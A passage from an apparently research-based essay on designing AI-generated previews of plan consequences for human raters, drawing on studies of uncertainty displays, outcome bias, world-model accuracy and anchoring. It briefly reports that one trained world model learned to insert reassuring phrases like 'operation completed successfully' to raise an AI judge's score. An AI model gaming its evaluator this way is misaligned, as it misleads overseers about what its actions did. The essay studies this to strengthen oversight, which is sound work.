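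Both studies measured trust more than the quality of decisions. An older experiment, Joslyn and LeClerc's (2012) *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, is closer to a rater's work. Participants decided, night after night, whether to pay for salting icy roads. Those who saw a probability of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions, trusted the forecast more, and kept using it when its errors grew.

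There is less evidence from medicine. According to Trevena and colleagues, confidence intervals have little effect on how large patients think a risk is, but they increase worry, and it isn't clear how well patients understand them. Scattered icons don't change the perceived risk either, although in one study a display of randomness left people less sure about the risk. Nobody had tested either kind of display on real medical decisions. According to the IPDAS papers and the 2025 review by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, there isn't enough evidence to give firm advice on conveying uncertainty.

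A preview could reasonably show a numerical range with the number of records behind it, and a quality rating with a reason whenever the evidence is weak, though the case for this format is mostly by analogy. Showing the forecaster's own confidence score ("92% sure") is riskier, because such scores can make raters defer to the forecaster.

### One simulated future for each plan

The forecaster can write one future for each plan, as in RLHS, instead of giving a rate. Suppose it draws the two futures independently at random, with a 5% chance of an outage under Plan A and a 3% chance under Plan B. A rater would then see one of the following combinations.

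| What the two futures show | Calculation | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No outage under either plan | 0.95 × 0.97 | 92.15% |
| An outage under Plan A only | 0.05 × 0.97 | 4.85% |
| An outage under Plan B only | 0.95 × 0.03 | 2.85% |
| An outage under both plans | 0.05 × 0.03 | 0.15% |

The futures differ in 7.7% of comparisons (4.85 + 2.85). In 37% of those cases (2.85/7.7), the difference favours Plan A, even though Plan A is more likely to have an outage. A forecaster that always wrote the most likely future would do no better, because it would never show an outage.

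During training, this noise can average out. Over 10,000 comparisons of plans like these, about 485 pairs of futures would favour the careful plan and 285 the riskier one. The careful plan's expected lead is 200, with a standard deviation of about 28, so the riskier plan would almost never come out ahead. Over 100 comparisons, the expected lead is 2 and the standard deviation 2.8, so the riskier plan could easily come out ahead by chance. The expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 770 comparisons.

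Averaging works only if each comparison uses newly sampled futures. If a developer stores one future per plan and shows it to fifty raters, all fifty see the same chance outcome. Averaging also does not remove the forecaster's systematic errors, and the remaining signal is weak. A rater who tosses a coin whenever the futures look alike would pick Plan B 51% of the time, which gives Plan B a lead of 0.04 in the reward model. The gentler wording in the earlier example added 0.2, five times as much.

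A developer can reduce the noise by simulating both plans under the same conditions. Suppose every clash that stops the company's orders under Plan B would also stop them under Plan A. The two simulated futures then differ in only 2% of comparisons, but every difference favours Plan B, so about 200 comparisons give the same reliability.

When a user is approving a single action, the preview should give the rate of outages, because the user can't average over many simulated futures. A single future for Plan A shows no trouble 95% of the time. A plan with half the risk would show no trouble 97.5% of the time, so one trouble-free future hardly helps the user tell the two plans apart. If the user instead sees one of the 5% of Plan A's futures with an outage, they may reject the plan even if it was the best available.

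### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People find it hard to set aside a known outcome when judging a decision, even with all the facts in front of them. A rater may therefore give a simulated outage too much weight, although it is only one draw among many. Baron and Hershey (1988) named this habit in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one of their cases, a doctor performs a heart operation on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision as better when the man survived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

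The pattern held across five experiments on medical decisions and gambles. The outcome affected how competent the decision maker seemed and whether students would let that person decide for them. In the gambles, students also thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly. Students who were asked said outcomes should not count in such judgements, but let them count anyway. Aiyer, Feldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with nearly 700 people online and found a larger effect than the original.

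Each outcome in these experiments was a line of text about an imaginary patient, much like a simulated future. Outcome bias would therefore probably carry over to previews, though nobody seems to have tested this. The effect of the rejected option suggests that showing two futures side by side could distort a rating twice, once through the luck in each plan's outcome.

Outcome bias does less harm when the outcome reveals a fact that didn't depend on luck, such as the TV's resolution in the RLHS shop. An outage that follows 5 updates in 100 is much weaker evidence about the plan that preceded it.

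### Patient stories in decision aids

A simulated future also reads like a story, and medicine has some experience of mixing stories with statistics. Trevena and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between bypass surgery and a less invasive but less effective heart treatment. The share who chose surgery depended on which patients' stories they read with the figures:

- 58% with no stories;
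- 37% when the numbers of good and bad stories were in proportion to the statistics;
- 34% when they were out of proportion.

Balancing the stories made little difference here. Adding a proportionate set changed the share of people choosing surgery by 21 percentage points, and unbalancing the set changed it by only 3 more. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, though, people were less likely to choose surgery when they read more bad stories about it than good ones than when they read equal numbers of each. Nobody can say what share should have chosen surgery, but the statistics were the same throughout.

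Stories can also change how likely and how severe an outcome seems, shifting both *p* and *u* in a rater's judgement. In a study of vaccination, they made side effects seem less likely but more severe, and emotional stories had the greater effect on perceived risk. Trevena and colleagues expect stories about outcomes to distort people's sense of likelihood more than stories about what an experience is like. A preview could therefore describe a morning without orders to help the rater judge how bad an outage is, and use the table to show how often outages happen.

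Pictures of the statistics seem to be the best protection against the influence of anecdotes. In another experiment on heart treatment, anecdotes had no significant effect on choices when icon arrays and a quiz reinforced the figures, and the icon arrays were responsible for this. Trevena, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids*, likewise list the influence of anecdotes among the biases that visual formats can reduce. A preview that includes a simulated future should therefore have icon arrays, which are optional in a preview made up of numbers.

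### Displays of many draws

Some displays show many possible outcomes instead of one. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one random draw. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) compared such plots with error bars and violin plots, which draw the shape of a distribution. People were much more accurate with the animation when judging how often one quantity would exceed another. For most questions about a single quantity, the three displays did equally well.

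This seems to conflict with the thyroid cancer experiment, where moving icons led people to worse choices. The movement in that experiment only made the icons harder to count, whereas in a hypothetical outcome plot it conveys the information. But these plots work poorly for rare events. At 0.4 seconds a frame, 100 draws take 40 seconds, and in that time the viewer would have to notice about five outages under one plan and three under the other.

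A quantile dot plot shows the draws all at once. It stacks a fixed number of dots along a scale, and each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, so each of 50 dots stands for 2%. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Kay and colleagues, 2018), people repeatedly decided when to leave for a bus, with money at stake. People who saw 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information, and their decisions were more consistent. The dots also did better than a written statement of the odds.

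Dot plots suit outcomes that vary in amount, such as the length of an outage in hours. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a dot plot has only two positions and gives the same information as an icon array.

A set of raw simulations is less reliable than it looks. If the forecaster simulates 100 futures for each plan, Plan B will show more outages than Plan A about 18% of the time, and the counts will tie another 11% of the time. A developer who can run thousands of simulations should count the outages and print the rate, adding the range if only 100 runs are possible.

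Adding more kinds of display can also hurt performance. In *Computer-Using World Model*, AI agents chose actions with the help of predicted screens from office software. Predicted images alone raised the scores of all four agents. Adding a text description of the same prediction lowered the scores again, and two agents did worse than they had with no preview. The researchers suspect that the text and image sometimes contradicted each other. People may handle such conflicts better, but that needs testing.

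### How accurate the simulations are

So far the draws have come from a forecaster with the right probabilities. Two papers at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, show how far language models fall short of this when they predict what ordinary software will do. Mei, Guo and colleagues (*R-WoM*, 2025) gave three models a screen and an action and asked which of two screens came next. The wrong option was the most similar screen from the same task. The models were right 77% to 86% of the time. A model that could identify the right screen in 72% of cases and guessed in the rest would score 86%.

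The same models did worse on whole tasks, where only 50% to 65% of the full procedures they wrote matched the software's documentation. When Mei and colleagues let agents look ahead by simulating the results of their actions, the benefit stopped growing after about two simulated steps, or three when the world model could consult tutorials. In the conference version, tutorials raised agents' success by up to 23.4% in relative terms. The models are now old (the newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and the test of full procedures had only 40 samples.

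*Computer-Using World Model*, the other paper, covers single steps in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Training raised the accuracy of its model's written predictions from 0.60 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by an AI judge. A stricter test checked whether an agent took the same next action after reading the prediction as it did after seeing the real screen. One agent did so 56% of the time and another did so 47% of the time.

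A more recent test, *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), included stronger models and fed each predicted phone screen back into the world model to predict the next. The best models' screens looked usable more than 99% of the time. But even the best model supported, on average, only the first 16.7% of a real sequence of actions before one became impossible, equivalent to two actions out of twelve. Fu and colleagues attributed 42% of 200 failed runs to missing knowledge of the software, 33% to small errors that grew, and 25% to losing context, such as a search term.

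A prediction can look right and still be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave models the complete state of a simulated system, an action and the code that would carry it out, then asked them to predict both the message the system would return and its resulting state. The table gives the results for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Changes the action makes | Message exactly right | Resulting state exactly right |
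|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

For the software update, such a forecaster might correctly predict the line "installation complete" but get the condition of the order database wrong. The test is strict, because a single wrong entry counts as a failure and some entries, such as clock times, may be impossible to predict. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the task, and it got more states right than any of the large general models.

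*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, from command lines to phone apps. The best scored 58.7 out of 100, barely ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.4 at 58.3, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities judged. During training, the model learned to raise its score from an AI judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, so the developers had to add automatic checks that these phrases couldn't influence. A forecaster can thus learn to sound reassuring even when no human rates its predictions.

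None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Models are already far better at using software than at predicting what it will do. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports an agent that completes 93.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of desktop work. If a copy of the system exists, having an agent carry out the plan in that copy will often give a better preview than asking a model to predict the result.

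### How errors grow, and how little one step adds

The earlier calculation, in which seven steps at 90% accuracy left a 48% chance of a correct chain, assumed independent errors. *World Model Science* (2026) finds that AI agents' errors cluster in time and set off cascades, which can grow larger in longer tasks. For a given average accuracy, clustering means that more chains contain no errors than the simple formula predicts, but those that fail go badly wrong. A preview with clustered errors is therefore usually accurate but occasionally very different from what would actually happen.

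Accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to accuracy over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model in a navigation task. At the longer distance, the two versions with the best one-step predictions did worse at planning than random actions. Three versions are too few to explain why, but a developer should test a forecaster at the distance the preview will cover.

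Very short previews, by contrast, may add nothing. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two otherwise identical models to rank possible actions in phone apps, one using only the current screen and the other also using a prediction of the next screen. The predictions made no detectable difference to how well the model ranked the actions. They improved an untrained evaluator's performance by 2.5 percentage points, but by only 1.2 when the same predictions were given as text. All of these evaluators were AI models. Like the trained evaluator, an experienced human rater can probably predict what the next click will do.

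### Where a preview should stop

A preview is most useful between the steps that raters can foresee themselves and those that the forecaster gets wrong. For step *n*, let *q* be the chance that the forecast is right and *h* the chance that the rater's own guess would be. If raters adopt whatever the preview shows, including that step gains

$$w_n\,(q_n - h_n) - c$$

where *w* is how much the step matters and *c* is the cost of reading about it. The table uses a forecaster that is right 90% of the time at each step, with independent errors, and invented figures for the raters.

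| Step | Forecaster right | Raters right unaided | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | −5 |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | +6 |
| 3 | 73% | 65% | +8 |
| 4 | 66% | 60% | +6 |
| 5 | 59% | 60% | −1 |

The simulation should stop after step 4, or earlier if the gain doesn't justify the reading time. It can also leave out step 1. A developer can measure both columns on past updates, with the results hidden, in the same trial used to decide whether to adopt previews.

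This rule seems to conflict with the earlier one, that a preview should run until the slowest important consequence can appear. Break-ins take weeks, and no current model can simulate weeks of office computing step by step. The forecaster can follow both rules by switching to another method where the simulation stops. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends returning regularly to observed evidence instead of trusting one long simulation, but says that no remedy removes the problem. For the update, the forecaster would simulate only the first night and, as before, take the 30-day break-in figure from past records.

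When a user approves a single action, the preview can stop at the next point where someone will see real results and can still change the plan. Plan B has such a point after a week, when ten computers have run the new version and the other 190 are untouched. Plan A has none, so its preview has to cover everything that could follow from the first night. If the forecaster can't predict that far ahead more accurately than the user can, the agent should propose a smaller step that the user can undo.

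## Ordering the screen so that raters do not defer to the preview

A rater who sees the preview first may miss the incompatible add-on, as in the earlier example. Even a rater who has already found it and estimated a 25 in 100 chance of an outage under Plan A may lower that estimate after seeing the preview's figure of 5 in 100. Researchers have tested both the order in which people see AI advice and how much of the AI's opinion it contains.

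### Anchoring and over-reliance

Anchoring affects a rater's estimate whether the preview is right or wrong. The usual measure is the weight of advice,

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. A rater who moves from 25 to 15 after seeing 5 has a weight of (15 − 25)/(5 − 25) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the rater ignored the preview, and a weight of 1 that they adopted it.

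A positive weight can be reasonable. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. If outages really follow 5 in 100 updates like this one, the rater became more accurate by moving from 25 to 15.

Over-reliance, by contrast, shows up only when the preview is wrong, when raters who see it are less accurate than raters who don't. Some researchers instead count how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) does, but that can overstate the harm. Suppose the preview favours the worse plan in 100 comparisons. Raters without the preview would pick the worse plan in 40 of them, and raters with it do so in 55. Agreement is 55%, but the preview accounts for only 15 percentage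 points of that. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) comes closer to measuring the AI's effect by counting how many people switched, among those whose first answer differed from the AI's.

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which raters reject or ignore a preview that is right.

Anchoring can occur without over-reliance. If the company counts a break-in as four outages, Plan B has a total harm of 3 + 4 × 3 = 15. The preview lowers the rater's estimate of Plan A's outages from 25 to 15, which reduces its total harm from 25 + 4 × 1 = 29 to 15 + 4 × 1 = 19, so the rater still picks Plan B. The choice would change only if the rater estimated fewer than 11 outages for Plan A.

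Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved accuracy on average, and the experts gave its estimate almost as much weight as their own first one. In about 7% of cases, they changed a correct assessment to an incorrect one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Under time pressure, they gave the AI's estimate more weight. These reversals did not become more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without the AI.

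Expertise only partly protects readers from deferring to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study of brain scans, in which false alarms from an AI made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of healthy scans but did not change how often the most experienced readers rated scans "unremarkable".

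### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

The closest experiment to AI rating is by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people recruited online to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Help was available from an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence.

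On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The researchers therefore used the AI's answers for the sentences it was confident about and focused on the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time, which made it less accurate than the raters it was helping.

The main experiment had ten conditions, with about 72 different people in each. One group worked without the AI's help. Another saw only the AI's search results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Everyone who had help also read warnings that it could mislead them.

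| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(A caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but its statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The "about 45%" follows from the other two figures in its row.)

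Showing raters the AI's reasoning with its verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. The two effects almost cancelled out, and the small overall gain could be due to chance. Evidence alone helped less when the AI was right, but raters did no worse with it when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that search results and quotations may remain useful, and even correct, when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

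These figures also give a rough estimate of when verdicts would be worth showing. Compared with evidence alone, verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, verdicts would make ratings more accurate only when the AI was right at least 74% of the time. A forecaster may be that reliable for routine updates, but those comparisons need human raters least.

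The evidence against verdicts is stronger than the evidence for quotations. The harm from reasoning with verdicts was far too large to be explained by chance. The gain from quoted evidence alone had a *p*-value of 0.023, but the study tested nine kinds of help. Even if none of them made any difference, at least one result that strong would appear about one time in five.

Confidence scores didn't solve the problem. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict alone lowered raters' accuracy by an amount that could be chance, but showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered it by a statistically significant amount. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports the opposite, that showing an AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. The difference may come from the choice of sentences. The scores for the 280 hard sentences all lay between 50% and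 62%, so they could hardly help a rater tell a right verdict from a wrong one.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions, this time offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than raters without help on the cases the AI got wrong. Every kind of help also slowed raters down, and search results alone did so the most.

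The study qualifies the earlier advice to show a preview only when the forecaster predicts better than the raters do. The AI's judgments were worse than the raters', yet its evidence seems to have helped them. A forecaster that predicts less well than experienced administrators on past updates may still be good at finding the three earlier updates most similar to the one under review.

### When the raters had practised

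Jain and colleagues later reran four of the conditions, with about 471 people in each. They drew on the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then done similar tasks. Without help, these raters were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier run. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

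A preview that helps new raters in their first week may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later. In the study's best result, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and a majority of raters with evidence decided the rest. Accuracy on all the sentences reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. But that last experiment was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the extra 2 points may come from practice.

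### Suggested labels and independent opinions

In fact-checking, researchers can see whether advice made people more or less accurate. Many ratings have no agreed answer, so researchers can see only how much the advice swayed the raters. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this influence in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations.

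The main task was to label 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19, using a list of 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in one of three forms: a line of text, the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form.

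Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the form of the suggestions. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The suggestions also changed how often annotators found particular themes in the conversations. Unassisted annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations, while those who saw the text suggestions found it in 19.

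Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them, and annotators adopted the suggestions at high rates in all three forms. A note such as "this forecast is by an AI" is honest, but a developer shouldn't expect it to protect raters from anchoring.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without them, 78 seconds with text suggestions and 66 with highlighted labels. The groups with suggestions also had to answer a question about the suggestions' quality, which may explain the increase. These groups felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple test questions about as often as the others.

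Nobody can say whether the annotators with suggestions were more accurate, because the themes are a matter of interpretation. Either way, the effect is a problem for an evaluation. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. The same model scored 0.47 against annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. A forecaster would look better in the same way if a developer checked it against the estimates of raters who had already seen its figures.

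Developers often collect several ratings of the same output because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If all five follow the preview, their majority is as accurate as the preview, but their agreement makes the rating look unusually reliable.

### Judging first and seeing the advice second

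An obvious remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see any advice. The usual starting point is an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to make people think. When the AI was wrong, people followed it in 64% of their choices if the suggestion appeared at once and in 48% with the forcing designs, and the share of correct choices rose from 8% to 27%.

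That is a large improvement, but people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs reduced over-reliance but left much of it in place. They made no difference to accuracy over all the meals. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

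*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders directly by giving 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards, while doctors who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The 3-point difference could be chance, but doctors who had the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%. A procedure that makes people more independent can reduce accuracy when the adviser is better than the person.

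In the trial, doctors in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the system before it gave a second opinion. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but from the transcripts it appeared to be influenced by the doctor's answer. A forecaster should therefore never receive the rater's first answer, and the simplest safeguard is to produce the preview before the rater starts.

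Order mattered more in an experiment whose material was more like a preview's. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate four products and rate them again after each new piece of information. Half saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four of the reviews, and half saw the reviews first. The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each summary, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

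In the study's statistical model, the AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The reviews could therefore correct a first impression from the summary, but a summary shown after the reviews often left opinions unchanged.

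Negative summaries shown first moved opinions by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 for positive ones, perhaps because people already liked the products from their descriptions and their opinions had little room to rise. A preview with one alarming figure could similarly sway raters more than a reassuring preview.

People didn't always notice how much the summary influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. Recording raters' answers before and after they see the preview is therefore more reliable than asking them whether it influenced them.

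The products in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no correct rating, so it measures anchoring and can't show which order leads to better judgements. Its practical lesson is to show raters the underlying material before anyone's summary of it. For the software update, the rater should see the plans and the release notes before the forecaster's figures.

### When people stick to their first answer

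The main objection to judging first is that raters may anchor on their own first judgement instead of the preview, since a rater who has written "Plan B" has a position to defend. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a study in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. In another study it cites, people became more certain when advice agreed with their first judgement, but agreement in these studies does not show that either the judgement or the advice was right.

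*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people also tend to discount advice that is far from their own estimate, though it cites one study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's figures even when they strongly disagreed at first. This discounting would be worst when a preview could help most, for example when a rater puts the chance of an outage at 2 in 100 and the records show 25 in 100.

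In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first were still willing to revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. In some of those 83 cases, they were probably given good advice that they didn't take.

Raters lose more accuracy through this stubbornness when the forecaster is better than they are. Suppose the raters' and the forecaster's estimates of the outage rate are both typically off by 8 percentage points, with independent errors. Averaging the two with equal weight gives a typical error of 5.7 points. A rater who gives the preview the usual weight of 0.3 gets 6.1, which is almost as good. But if the forecaster is typically off by only 3 points, a weight of 0.3 still leaves an error of 5.7, nearly twice what the rater would get by copying the preview.

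A developer who has both the first estimate and the preview can do this weighting without the rater. If tests show that the forecaster should get a weight of 0.8, a program can apply it to the first estimates, even if the raters themselves would give the preview too little weight. But if raters see the preview before they give an estimate, nobody can recover their independent opinions.

Before seeing the preview, a rater may not know what to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When correct answers earned money, the figures were 39% and 7%. Allowing "can't tell" as a first rating would record this uncertainty and show developers where raters most need the preview and where their second rating is likely to do little more than copy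 it.

### Presenting opposing cases

Another idea is to keep the order and show arguments on both sides. A screen could put the strongest argument that Plan A's outage figure is too low next to the strongest argument that it is too high, so that neither becomes the default.

The only direct evidence here is the DeepMind condition in which raters saw two opposing outputs. Their accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference could be chance. Raters did significantly worse with opposing outputs than with search results and evidence.

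Jain and colleagues give reasons not to dismiss the method. They hadn't trained their model to argue for a given side, and the screen held twice as much text as the next longest version, so raters may have stopped reading. Earlier research they cite found that debate between AI systems helps a judge mainly when the systems know something the judge doesn't. A forecaster with access to thousands of update records might meet that condition.

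Showing a single output with reasoning and a verdict made raters do much worse on cases the AI got wrong, while showing two opposing outputs didn't. If a developer has to show an argued conclusion, for instance because the reasoning is too complicated to leave out, adding the opposite argument probably removes both the harm and the benefit of showing it.

### A screen with two ratings

These results suggest a procedure with a rating on each side of the preview. It resembles the judge–advisor system, a standard method in research on advice, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as a first prediction, then the AI's advice, then a final decision. For the software update it would have four steps:

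1. Show the plans, the release notes and the table of outcomes with its cells empty. The rater estimates the most important outcomes and chooses Plan A, Plan B or "can't tell".
2. Lock these answers and fill in the forecaster's figures, with the grounds for each one: how many past updates it comes from, how closely they resemble this one, and which facts the forecaster lacked.
3. Ask for the same estimates and choice again. A rater who changes an answer says which figure or record was the reason.
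4. Store both sets of answers with the version of the preview that the rater saw.

The second step shows no overall verdict. This rules out a line such as "Plan B recommended", a total harm score, a green column beside a red one, or a percentage for how sure the forecaster is. The program that multiplies frequencies by importance should run only after the second rating, because its total amounts to a verdict.

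No experiment has tested this procedure on consequence previews, so applying the fact-checking results to forecasts relies on analogy. The analogy is weakest for the figures, because "5 in 100" may itself be an AI's conclusion, while a quotation from a website exists regardless of what the AI concludes from it. A figure the forecaster counted from real outage records is close to evidence, but one that a language model reached by judgement is more like the verdicts that misled DeepMind's raters. In that case, a cautious developer could show the most similar past updates first and the figure after them.

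Raters also can't check a forecast the way they check a fact, because nobody can look up what will happen next month. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. The grounds in a preview should therefore be quick to check. For example, if a preview includes "Three of the five outages involved this add-on" with a link to the three records, a rater can compare that with the release notes in a minute.

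Time limits would undermine this ordering. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to answer rather than 10. Paying raters per comparison creates similar pressure because it rewards them for accepting the preview and moving on.

The extra rating may not add much time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case and doctors who had the AI from the start took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, or about 15%. The proportional increase would probably be larger for a quick comparison of two update plans, so raters estimate only the most important outcomes in the first step.

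Keeping both ratings lets the developer decide later which one to use. The second should be used to train the reward model only if it proves more accurate on past updates whose results are known (the subject of the next section). If a rater switched from one plan to the other, the developer can ask someone who hasn't seen the preview for another opinion. If nearly every rater ends up at the forecaster's figure, the five ratings mostly repeat the forecast.

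Users who approve an agent's actions won't fill in two forms each time. For routine actions, the preview can appear immediately. For an action that is hard to undo, the agent could ask one question, such as "What do you expect this to change?", and show the preview after the user answers. Judging by the meal experiment, a short enforced wait might work as well, but nobody seems to have compared the two on real approvals.

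## Testing a preview before its ratings are used

A developer can tell whether this screen helps raters only by testing it on cases with known correct answers. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for consequence previews. The design below borrows from trials of other kinds of AI advice, most of them from 2025 and 2026, so it also relies on analogy.

### A trial with three groups of raters

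For the software update, a case is a pair of plans with enough past records to show which was better. A single update isn't enough, because one outage under Plan A may be bad luck. Even 100 updates of each kind can't distinguish a rate of 5 in 100 from 3 in 100, so the developer needs thousands of records or plans that differ more. The developer then weights the true frequencies by the company's importance values, and the plan with the lower total harm is the right answer. Neither the raters nor the forecaster should have seen these records.

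One group of raters gets no preview, a second gets previews that show the true frequencies, and a third gets previews with deliberate errors in some cases. All three groups rate each case twice, as on the two-rating screen. The group without a preview looks at the plans again, since otherwise the other groups might do better just because they had more time to think.

Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial with planted errors before running it. Doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice scored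 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so the drop on those cases may have been closer to 28 points. Every doctor had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. A preview trial needs a group without a preview to test whether a flawed preview is worse than none.

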